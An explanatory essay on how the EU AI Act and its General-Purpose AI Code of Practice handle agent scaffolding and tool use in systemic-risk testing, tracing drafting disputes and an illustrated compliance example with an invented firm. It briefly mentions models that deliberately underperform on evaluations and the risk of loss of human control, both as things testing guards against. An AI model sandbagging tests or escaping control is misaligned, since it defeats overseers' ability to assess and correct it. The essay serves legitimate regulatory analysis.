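# Agentic scaffolding and tool use in systemic-risk assessment under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

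## Models, systems and agents in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for both AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is a working product with a model inside it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess whether those models could cause harm on a large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this.

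AI agents make it hard to decide what a systemic-risk assessment should cover. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web, running programs or sending messages. A developer could test the model alone, by grading its answers to questions, or test it together with the browser, command line and control software that customers will connect to it. The results may differ a good deal, because a model that can only describe an attack on a computer network poses a different risk from the same model with a terminal it could use to attempt one. The choice also affects which companies have to do the work. If the developer assesses only the model, the firms that build agents are left to deal with any risk the tools add. If the assessment also covers the tools, the developer has to test set-ups that other firms design and that it may never see.

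### How an agent works

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists the properties that set an agent apart. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software (tool use), carries out intermediate steps without asking a person each time, changes things in the world, and adjusts its plan to the results. The guide treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

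The underlying mechanism is a fairly simple loop. For example, a user might ask a coding agent, one of the categories in the taxonomy, to repair a program that fails one of its tests.

1. The control software, or scaffolding, assembles a text: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model generates a reply. In this case the reply is a request in a fixed format to run the tests.
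3. The scaffolding picks out the request, checks it against the permissions that a programmer has set, and runs the command on a computer.
4. The command produces an error message pointing to line 40. The scaffolding adds the message to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model generates another request, this time to replace line 40. The loop repeats until the model's reply contains no further request, or until the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost.

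An agent uses trained weights, the numbers adjusted during training, only when the model generates a reply. The rest is ordinary software that a programmer wrote and can change in an afternoon. Some of it, such as the test runner, may well be older than language models. Scaffolding also manages memory by trimming, summarising or storing text when a long job produces more than the model can take in at once. More elaborate scaffolding calls several copies of a model and uses one to check another's work.

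Tool use is only partly a matter of ordinary software, though. Developers train their models to pick a suitable tool and write a valid request for it, so part of the skill is in the weights. What a model can do with that skill depends on what it is connected to. The agent in the example can suggest a repair if it has read-only access to a company's code, but with write access and the deployment password, an agent with the same weights can put a faulty repair into a live product. What a configuration lets a model do is usually called an "affordance".

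### What "base model" can mean

Arguments about scope are often about whether a developer should test only the "base model", a phrase people use for at least three things.

To an engineer, it usually means the raw pretrained network, as it stands after the first and longest stage of training, when it has learned to predict the next piece of text. This network does not reliably follow instructions, and its developer has not yet trained it to work as an agent. Customers often cannot buy it, and testing only this network would miss whatever later training adds.

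In policy discussion, the phrase more often refers to the released model without tools. The developer has trained this model to follow instructions, to refuse some of them and, typically, to write tool requests, but it isn't connected to anything that would carry those requests out. A customer who sends plain text through a provider's programming interface and gets plain text back is using the model in this form.

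Others use "base model" to mean the released model with its provider's tools. Many chat products include web search and a code interpreter, and some providers also sell these tools through their API, where customers can switch them on with a line of code and so use scaffolding they did not build. "Test the base model only" can therefore mean testing a model that is never released or testing something close to a finished agent.

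Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose a clearer distinction. For present-day neural networks, they define a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, scaffolding and tools belong to the system even when the model's provider supplies them. The definition is good for deciding what a model is but less useful for deciding how to test one, because even a single typed question needs some software to deliver it.

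A court in China has already had to distinguish between a model and the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat dispute, in which the court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had led the model to produce the material.

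### Definitions and the systemic-risk tier

Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They note that regulators tend to define particular kinds of model without defining the general term. The AI Act follows this pattern. Article 3 in the European Commission's online text of the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

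That article defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

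The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through other companies to the final user.

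Article 3 leaves open whether a model's "capabilities" include what it can do only with tools. Suppose a model can break into a network only when it has a terminal. The terminal does nothing by itself and little with a weaker model, which is a reason to count the ability as the model's. But the ability appears only when the two are combined, and the Act already calls that combination a "system".

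Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Point (e) of Annex XIII, on benchmarks and evaluations, includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Recital 111 lists the same factors.

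Lawmakers therefore treated access to tools as a feature of a model, at least when deciding which models need closer supervision. This supports a broad reading of the assessment duty, but only modestly, because a criterion for selecting models does not determine how providers must test them. A model that passes the computing threshold is also presumed to be in the systemic-risk tier whatever tools it has.

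### What Article 55 requires

Once a model is in the tier, Article 55(1) gives its provider four duties:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- (b) assess the systemic risks that the model's development, marketing or use could create for the EU, along with the sources of those risks, and mitigate them;
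- (c) track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The dispute about scope arises from the difference between duties (a) and (b). Duty (a) concerns the model, while duty (b) extends to risks from "use", and hardly anyone uses a model except through a system. On one reading, a provider cannot assess the risks of use without some picture of the scaffolding and tools that users will attach. On the other, duty (a) sets out what a provider has to test, "use" calls for reasoning about foreseeable consequences, and whoever builds a finished product is responsible for testing it. The wording supports the first reading on risk assessment, but it does not require the provider to run experiments on agents to make that assessment.

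Duty (c) also suggests that the model rules were never fully separate from systems. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, so a model provider's reporting duty depends on events in products. Under Recital 97, the model rules also continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. A provider that builds its own model into its own product therefore has the obligations for both models and systems.

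Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent design, choice of tools and operating environment. They conclude that risk management for agents has to continue after deployment. They also argue that some safeguards, such as preventing the model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model, because otherwise every agent developer would have to build an overlapping protection. Their argument favours dividing the work between model providers and agent developers over assigning it all to either.

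### The separate rules for systems

A provider that wants a narrow model assessment can argue that the Act deals with agents elsewhere, in its rules for AI systems. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, with the model's provider responsible for the model and the agent's provider responsible for the agent. The strength of the provider's argument depends on what the system rules cover and when they start to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most demanding of these rules.

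| Rules | What they reach | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Among others, harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Model duties (Article 55) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Systems that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, listed uses (Annex III) | For example recruitment and access to education | 2 December 2027 |
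| High-risk rules, regulated products (Annex I) | Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules set demanding requirements on risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They depend chiefly on what a system is for, and power alone does not trigger them. In the taxonomy of Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software triggers only the transparency article of the AI Act, although a separate law on the security of digital products may apply to the code. This is a problem for the reply above, because a coding agent has the tools that matter for a cyberattack. If the model's provider leaves those tools out of its assessment, the high-risk rules may not cover them either.

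That gap may be smaller than it looks. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough where the materials show such uses to be feasible and foreseeable. Many general-purpose agents could then fall under the high-risk rules, though not before December 2027.

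Supervision depends partly on whether the same company provides both the model and the system. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has sole authority over systems whose model comes from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office can therefore examine both the model and the system when a developer builds an agent on its own model, but an independent firm's agent on the same model will usually have a different supervisor from the model.

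### The Commission's view of agents

The Act's definitions do not include the word "agent". In its official guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says no new category is necessary. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will typically be an AI system because it has some form of interface. The existing definitions are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model as one with systemic risk, and that providers' risk management has to include agentic use. It describes these views as preliminary.

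Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. His concern has some basis, since the definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs but does not mention actions. However, the list opens with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and a tool request is itself an output that can alter a physical or virtual environment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition, which seems the better reading. That reading establishes that the Act applies to agents, but not how far a model provider must go in testing them. The Commission's guidance leaves that detail to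 the Code.

### The Code and the effect of signing it

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, which turn the Act's short duties into working procedures. Independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the general-purpose AI Code over several drafts, with comments from AI companies, civil society groups, academics and governments. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. The chapter that deals with scaffolding and tools, Safety and Security, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

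Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard with formal legal weight. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has the same duties as a signatory, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

According to Recital 41 of Regulation 2026/1744, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, under which regulators would start from the assumption that the provider has complied. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code brings such a presumption. Harmonised standards do grant one, for the obligations they cover. A signatory that tests its model with tools as the Code prescribes therefore has a recognised way to show that it meets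 Article 55, but the AI Office can still find that it has not.

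## The dispute over scope during drafting

The Code went through three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version. Each draft concerned models but also required providers to consider the systems people build from them. The dispute was over how far that duty should go. Microsoft and other model providers wanted the Code to focus on the model itself, while the drafters thought a model's tools and surrounding software were too important to leave out.

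Microsoft's papers argue for a narrow scope in some detail, but they give only one company's view. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, followed by 354 and 336 responses to surveys on the first and second drafts.

### How the three drafts changed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained the broadest testing duty. Under Sub-Measure 10.5, a provider would test its model in a system representative of intended and foreseeable use, and in one "where the model's maximum potential to pose systemic risks is revealed". For cyberattack risk, that might mean testing the model as an ordinary coding assistant and then as a purpose-built attack agent with a terminal and hacking tools. The drafters listed as an open question how this could work for providers that release their models openly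 or sell only to other businesses.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, would have required a provider with no systems of its own to enforce its licence terms so that each licensee tested the model inside a representative system. The licensee would have had to test as rigorously as the provider did, with some allowance for the licensee's resources. The draft dropped the "maximum potential" test, but Measure 10.4 still called for state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can do, and gave scaffolding and tool use as examples. For the highest risks, elicitation should take 75% as many engineering hours as the company's largest project outside safety.

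By March 2025 the drafters had dropped both the target and the licensing duty. Under Measure II.4.7 of the third draft, testing would take account of "reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into an AI system". A provider that built no systems and knew too little about its customers' systems to assess the risks would use "best efforts" to get the information from those customers.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
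|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding for elicitation | 10.4: an example in the measure | 10.4: an example, now with tool use | II.4.6: an example in text meant for a later recital |
| Provider's own systems | 10.5: test in a representative system | 10.5: test with similar scaffolding or tools, where relevant | II.4.7: largely unchanged |
| Other firms' systems | 10.5: covers foreseeable use, method left open | 10.5: make licensees test | II.4.7: best efforts to obtain information |
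| Monitoring after release | 11.4: adapt to customers and type of release | 10.12: licence terms as a fallback | II.4.14: provider chooses the methods |
| Access to tools as a source of risk | 6.3.3 | 3.4.3 | Appendix 1.4.3 |

The general principle that risk assessment should consider the system around a model grew stronger during drafting, even as the duties concerning customers shrank. In the first two drafts, a recital recognised that providers could often assess "some risks" best by considering how a model might be deployed in systems. In the third draft, the matching recital said that risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, "the system architecture and other software components" around the model. The drafters' reason was the importance of these components to the model's capabilities and safeguards. Because a recital guides interpretation and does not itself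 prescribe a test, this change did less to widen the scope than its wording suggests. The recital in the final Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) begins in much the same way.

The Act leaves open whether a model's "capabilities" include what it can do only with tools, such as breaking into a network. Under the third draft, the answer would not have mattered much, because a provider would have had to consider both capabilities and affordances as possible sources of risk. Appendix 1.4 listed the *capability* to use tools, including operating a computer, under model capabilities and *access* to tools under affordances.

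Other measures applied the same idea to changes over time. One suggested point for reassessing a model during development was just before its developer gave it network or internet access. If a later change in affordances undermined the case for releasing the model, the provider would have to update its Model Report, which sets out its risk assessment for the AI Office.

### What the model providers asked for

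Microsoft responded to the second draft with *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. It asked the drafters to limit risk evaluation and mitigation to practices that providers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer", to remove system-level deployment scenarios, and to narrow the monitoring of deployed systems. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it repeated these requests and asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every provider must assess.

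According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the papers to the federal economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. The drafters' survey on each draft had already closed, so the papers were lobbying aimed at a national government rather than survey responses.

Microsoft's April paper cites the wrong measure in one of its main requests. It asks the drafters to remove Measure II.11.1 in order to eliminate the system-level scenarios. In the third draft, that measure covers assessment by independent outside experts before a model goes on the market, and the paper cites it correctly for that purpose elsewhere. The provisions on deployment in systems are in Measure II.4.7. Taken literally, the amendment would have removed the outside assessments and kept the scenarios,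 though the surrounding text leaves little doubt about what Microsoft meant.

A group of model providers made similar objections in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They wanted Measure 10.5 removed or made voluntary because they thought it went beyond the Act and interfered with freedom of contract. They also wanted the drafters to label the second draft's sources of risk, which included access to tools, as voluntary. Some of the joint paper's passages on other subjects match Microsoft's February paper almost word for word, so the two documents are not independent evidence of what the industry thought.

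These requests would not necessarily have ended testing with tools. Microsoft objected to the engineering-hours target for elicitation, but did not ask in either paper for the elicitation measure itself to be deleted. So a provider could have dropped every deployment scenario and still tested what its model could do with a terminal. It is unclear whether such a test counts as a practice "exclusively at the model layer". If it does, Microsoft and the drafters disagreed less than it seemed, and mostly about products. If it doesn't, Microsoft's proposal would have removed much of what the drafters meant by elicitation.

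### Control over other companies' products

The providers' most practical argument was that a model's developer does not choose the tools, permissions and instructions its customers add, and often cannot see them. In their joint paper, the companies called enforcing testing through business licences burdensome and impractical, and impossible for open-source models. This is a good objection to the second draft's licensing duty, because a developer that lets anyone download its model does not know who all its users are, let alone whether they have tested their agents properly.

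Measure 10.5's duty to check customers' tests would have applied to fewer companies than the objection suggests, because it covered only providers that did not use the model in any system of their own. A company that sold both a chatbot and access to the underlying model had to take its own product into account when testing. The measure did not also require it to check its customers' tests, although a separate measure on monitoring could still require it to collect evidence from those customers.

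The control argument is much weaker for a provider's own agent, because the provider chooses the scaffolding and the connected tools and can change either one. The joint paper also objected to rules for such agents, but on the ground that they would overlap with the duties that companies deploying AI already have under the Act, rather than that providers lack control.

A provider can also learn something useful about a customer's product without seeing it. Many agents use browsers, terminals and code interpreters, and the provider can attach these tools to its model in a laboratory. A developer's lack of control over an openly released model is a reason to test it more. Once other people have copies, the developer can't withdraw them or change how they behave, so a test before release may be its last chance to act on what it finds.

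Microsoft's better point is that such testing has no obvious end. This was true of the first draft's "maximum potential" test, since a more determined team can nearly always build a better agent. But Microsoft overstated the scope of the second draft when it described the text as covering "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios" relevant to a risk. That draft tied a provider's tests to the systems the provider planned to build or use itself.

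The third draft only partly fixed this. Under Measure II.4.6, testers should match elicitation to what potential misusers could realistically achieve, which gives them a stopping point. But they should also find the "upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities, which could take far more work. A provider worried about cost would emphasise what misusers could realistically achieve, while a cautious regulator would emphasise the upper limit.

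### Overlap with the rules for AI systems

Microsoft also argued that the Act had already divided the work, with model providers assessing models and the rules for high-risk systems covering what companies built with them. It said the Code should explain how the two kinds of assessment fit together, without making model providers do both. This argument has some merit, because a company that builds a recruitment agent knows far more about its data, users and safeguards than the model's developer does.

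If an agent falls outside the high-risk rules, as a coding agent may, there may be no system-level risk assessment to complement the model assessment.

A defender of Microsoft's position could reply that legislators chose to leave this gap when they decided which systems deserved heavy duties, and that a voluntary code should not extend those duties by another route. The companies behind the joint paper made a version of this argument, writing that legislators had discussed liability for downstream activities at length and rejected it. But liability for a customer's conduct is different from a duty to test one's own model with ordinary tools. The Act already requires model providers to assess systemic risks from a model's "use", so a code that explains how to do this need not create a new duty. The legislative history therefore counts much more against the licensing duty than against tool-based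 testing.

Deliberate misuse is an even harder case for the overlap argument. A criminal who builds an attack agent will not carry out a risk assessment, whatever the high-risk rules require. The model's developer may be the only law-abiding company able to find out beforehand what such an agent could do. Microsoft's division of labour is more convincing for accidents in ordinary commercial products, where the company that builds the agent can test it and has a reason to.

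The overlap argument is strongest for harmful manipulation. The third draft described this risk partly in terms of what a model could do "when integrated into an AI system". Microsoft argued that manipulation is hard to measure at the model level because it depends heavily on how a company deploys the model, and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative systems. It wanted the Code to encourage providers to consider this risk rather than require them to.

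The drafters had already accepted similar reasoning about large-scale discrimination. In their joint paper, model providers had asked them to take it off the mandatory list, again because it depended on deployment. The third draft moved it to a list of other risks for possible consideration. The drafters explained that some serious risks were better handled through other parts of the Act or other laws. They therefore needed a reason to treat manipulation differently.

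There is a reasonable case for testing models for manipulation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems but does not require anyone to measure beforehand how manipulative a model could be. Testers can also study manipulation over a long conversation with little more than a chat interface, without reconstructing a customer's product.

Microsoft's criterion for including a risk was also stricter than the drafters'. In the second draft, the drafters considered whether a risk was "assessable at the level of model providers", meaning that suitable methods existed or could reasonably be developed. Microsoft wanted risks to be assessable at the level of the *model*. A provider can assess a model inside a test system, so a risk may meet the drafters' criterion but fail Microsoft's.

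### Monitoring and customer privacy

The argument about privacy was mostly about what happens after release. Under Measure 10.12 of the second draft, providers would use licence agreements to make customers share important evidence about systemic risks if they could not get enough information by other means. The drafters suggested a target of 50% of licensees reporting useful evidence on the most serious risks. They also encouraged providers selling API access to keep light, privacy-preserving logs.

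Model providers replied in the joint paper that they often cannot access business customers' data directly, and that logging by downstream companies would be impractical and bad for privacy. They wanted the Code to state that it imposed no general duty to monitor, in line with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Microsoft added that monitoring could conflict with the requirements of customers in highly regulated industries. A bank or hospital, for example, may be unable to let a supplier look through its records.

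Both papers proposed alternatives. The joint paper suggested scanning tools that customers could run. Microsoft thought it would be enough for model providers to receive reports from the companies that build and deploy systems, investigate them, and act where appropriate. Either approach would protect confidential data better, but both rely on customers to notice and report problems. A customer who is misusing a model will not report it, and an honest one may not realise that the model caused the problem.

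The drafters conceded most of this. In the third draft, they said that providers were not generally required to use particular techniques such as logging or licensing. Providers would still have to monitor models within their own systems and collect information about breaches of their use restrictions. Microsoft objected to these remaining duties too, because they overlapped with the Act's other rules. Privacy is a weaker reason to object to these duties, at least for products that the provider runs itself and whose data it already handles.

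Limits on monitoring are not a reason to leave tools out of testing before release, since a laboratory test needs no customer data. A provider that will see little of what its customers do with a model may have more reason to find out beforehand what the model can do with the tools they are likely to use.

### The argument from emergent risk

The drafters' own case for a wider scope began with risks that appear only when a model is connected to something else. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups on systemic risk. In the recitals to the third draft, they and their vice-chairs noted that systemic risks can depend on interactions between several models and systems. Elsewhere they gave the example of one malfunction setting off others. A test of the model alone may miss such risks, even if it is done correctly, because the behaviour occurs only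 when the parts are connected.

This is a good argument for testing the combination, but it doesn't show that the model's developer should do it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot foresee every mix of tools.

Who should test a model with a given set of tools depends largely on how common the combination is. Thousands of products may give a model a web browser and a command line, so it makes more sense for the developer to run an expensive test once than for every small company to repeat it. The developer is less able to test an agent connected to a bank's internal payment system, because only the bank and its suppliers know how that system works. When agents from several companies interact, nobody may be able to test the whole arrangement. For that case, the drafters mainly proposed that larger providers share evaluation tools and good practice, which would help but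 would not make anyone responsible for the result.

The obvious objection to testing even the common combinations is the work involved. The third draft gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and testing agents well takes a lot of engineering. The drafters tried to limit the work by letting providers start with simpler methods and skip the more elaborate ones if a simple but rigorous test ruled out a given level of risk. This works only if failure without tools is good evidence that the model would also fail with them. If scaffolding makes a model much more capable, a poor score on written questions is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

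The drafters were not sure that their general measures would be enough for agents. In all three drafts, they wrote that they might need to add a separate set of measures for models used in agentic systems, but none of the drafts contained one.

### Other positions

Some participants' aims did not match either side's position. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the Code as a way to manage the risks of the most powerful models. She compared them to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine and do not certify each vehicle model built with it. Taken literally, the comparison supports a model-level scope, but Marcus was defending strong duties for model developers, which Microsoft wanted to limit.

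The comparison is useful for thinking about tools, though it isn't exact, since EU law requires approval for types of whole vehicle as well as for many of their parts. Engineers run an engine under load on a test bench because they learn little by inspecting it while it is switched off. A developer could similarly test a model with a standard set of tools, without examining every product that contains it. The third draft required something fairly close to this.

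Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed many of the changes to the systemic-risk section but criticised the drafters for keeping "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". Like Microsoft, it wanted a different list of risks. But while Microsoft wanted providers to disclose less about their models, Hugging Face complained that the draft had weakened transparency, and it was particularly concerned about smaller developers. The dispute over scope also affects those developers, because if model providers do not test with tools, a small company building an agent has to find the dangers itself and will need good information about the model to do so.

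## What the final Code requires for scaffolding and tools

The final Code retained testing with tools but dropped most of the duties that would have extended into customers' businesses. Recital (b) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". It keeps the third draft's principle that risk assessment should consider reasonably foreseeable system architecture and other software, and also lists the computing resources available when the model runs.

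The two halves of the recital are compatible because the first concerns which companies have duties and the second what those companies must consider. Under recital (i), every measure should also be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This favours the broader reading where a measure is ambiguous about tools.

The glossary goes further than the recitals, stating that one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A model sold with its provider's own code interpreter is therefore a version of the model, although Sun and colleagues would assign the interpreter to the system. The testing rules also mention scaffolding and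 tools directly, so a provider would gain little by arguing that the AI Act's definitions override the glossary and that a model with tools and an interface is an "AI system" under the Act.

### Testing before release

Alder, an invented company that has signed the Code, will release a model in March. Customers will be able to let the model run code on Alder's servers. Alder also plans to launch a browser agent in September. It knows that another firm sells a security-testing agent built on a rival's model, which looks for weaknesses in clients' networks with their permission.

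Alder must finish a full risk assessment before the March release. It starts by identifying risks. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Alder must also look for others, using a list of possible sources of risk in Appendix 1.3. The list keeps the third draft's distinction between a model's ability to use tools and its access to them. It also includes autonomous operation, long-term planning, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

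Alder uses this list to write risk scenarios, and the scenarios shape the tests, but an entry on the list does not by itself require a test. In one scenario, a criminal gives the model a terminal and uses the model to break into hospital networks.

Appendix 3.2 requires providers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model and the risk of being deceived by a model that performs badly on purpose. Its examples include adapting scaffolding and tools, extra computing time, further training and better prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing practices, also treats scaffolding and tools as examples. Examples alone would let Alder leave out scaffolding whenever another technique worked as well, but the appendix also sets two minimum standards.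 The European Commission cites the paragraph containing these standards as one of the places where the Code deals with agentic use.

The first standard requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario. Competent criminals would write scaffolding for an attack on a hospital, so Alder has to write it for its tests too. The appendix does not specify how skilled or well funded these criminals are. The Code is more precise about outsiders who might try to steal a model, describing them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Without a similar description of misuse actors, Alder's own scenario largely determines how good its test agent has to be.

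The second standard is that tests must match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools. Expected use takes into account integrations "planned or considered for the model". It also takes into account integrations already in use with similar models, but only if the provider knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

For Alder, this has three consequences:

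- It must test the model with code execution, since customers will have that tool from the first day.
- It must test the model with a browser before March, even though the browser agent will not launch until September. It does not need the finished product, because equivalent scaffolding is enough.
- It must test the model with tools like those of the security-testing agent if the rival's model is "similar", meaning that Alder has reason to think its capabilities, tendencies and affordances are materially the same.

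Alder might try to avoid the third test by banning security work in its terms of service. That probably isn't enough, because forbidding a use does not exclude it. A provider that offers its model only to a few vetted customers would have a better argument, and one that lets anyone download the model would have almost none. The Code doesn't say how much certainty "exclude" requires.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, to the same elicitation standard. Alder can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none.

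Alder then sends the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must explain Alder's assumptions and uncertainties about how others will use the model and build it into systems. It must also describe how testers elicited the model's abilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be a record of every step it took. The AI Office can use these records to notice when a low score came from a badly built test agent, which a table of results would not show.

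### Changes after release

When Alder launches its browser agent in September, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model as part of that product. The launch alone does not require another full assessment, provided that the product resembles what Alder tested and nothing else has undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Alder may still need to run lighter tests, because providers must decide when to run these throughout a model's life, and a change in affordances is one possible trigger.

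In January, Alder decides to let the model control a computer's mouse and keyboard. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools" and a material change in how systems integrate the model.

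Timing depends on who makes the change. Alder is deliberately changing what it offers, so it must complete the update and the full assessment behind it before customers get computer control. It can reuse results that are still valid, such as its tests of biological knowledge. If it had already tested computer control thoroughly in March and its case for release covered the results, the new tool might not undermine that case. Providers therefore have some reason to test tools well in advance of selling them.

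An update is also due every six months for a provider's most capable models. The provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, but Alder could not do so after adding computer control.

Suppose an unknown firm then builds a much stronger agent by running several copies of Alder's model together with better memory software. The agent completes attacks that Alder's test agent could not. Alder has not broken the Code merely by not testing this agent, since it neither planned the integration nor knew of it. But its original tests still had to match what capable misuse actors could get the model to do, and its release decision had to include a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements in capability. A small firm's success within weeks of release would raise doubts about both the tests and the margin.

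Once Alder learns about the agent, it must check whether its case for accepting the risks still holds. If the case no longer holds, Alder must reassess the model and update its report. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so because it did not make the change itself. If the risks are no longer acceptable, Alder must take appropriate measures, which may include restricting access to the model or withdrawing it. If someone uses the agent in a serious cybersecurity breach, Alder must send an initial incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

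### Where the duty stops

The testing and record-keeping duties depend heavily on what a provider knows. Measure 10.1 requires Alder to keep a detailed description of how systems integrate its model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Alder must keep this description for ten years after release, and the AI Office can ask for it. The final text drops the third draft's requirement that a provider with too little information use best efforts to get more from its customers.

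This could reward a provider for asking its customers few questions. The Code limits the problem by requiring "appropriate" monitoring after release, and it suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. Providers must also tell customers and others about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. These measures may well reveal a widely used agent but are less likely to reveal one that a company uses privately.

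Another limit comes from how providers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may add other suitable measures, but they need not define a tier by access to tools. Alder could set a tier at the point where the model can break into a defended company network without human help. Better scaffolding might then move the model into that tier. If Alder instead set the tier at a score of 80% on a written examination about software vulnerabilities, giving the model a terminal might not affect whether it reaches the tier.

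Alder would have to consider its agent tests even if it chose a tier poorly, because its decision must take account of everything it learned during the analysis. But providers link safeguards to tiers, so a dangerous test result might not automatically lead to stronger safeguards. Capability tiers reflect the effect of tools only if the provider measures capability with the tools attached.

The Code places no duties on firms that build agents from other companies' models, unless they also provide a model with systemic risk and sign the Code. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires an agent's provider to obtain the model's technical documentation and to include the model's known limitations in its risk management under Article 9, though that article applies only to high-risk systems.

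### Whether scaffolding can make a firm a model provider

The firm with the stronger agent would have far more obligations if the law treated it as a model provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

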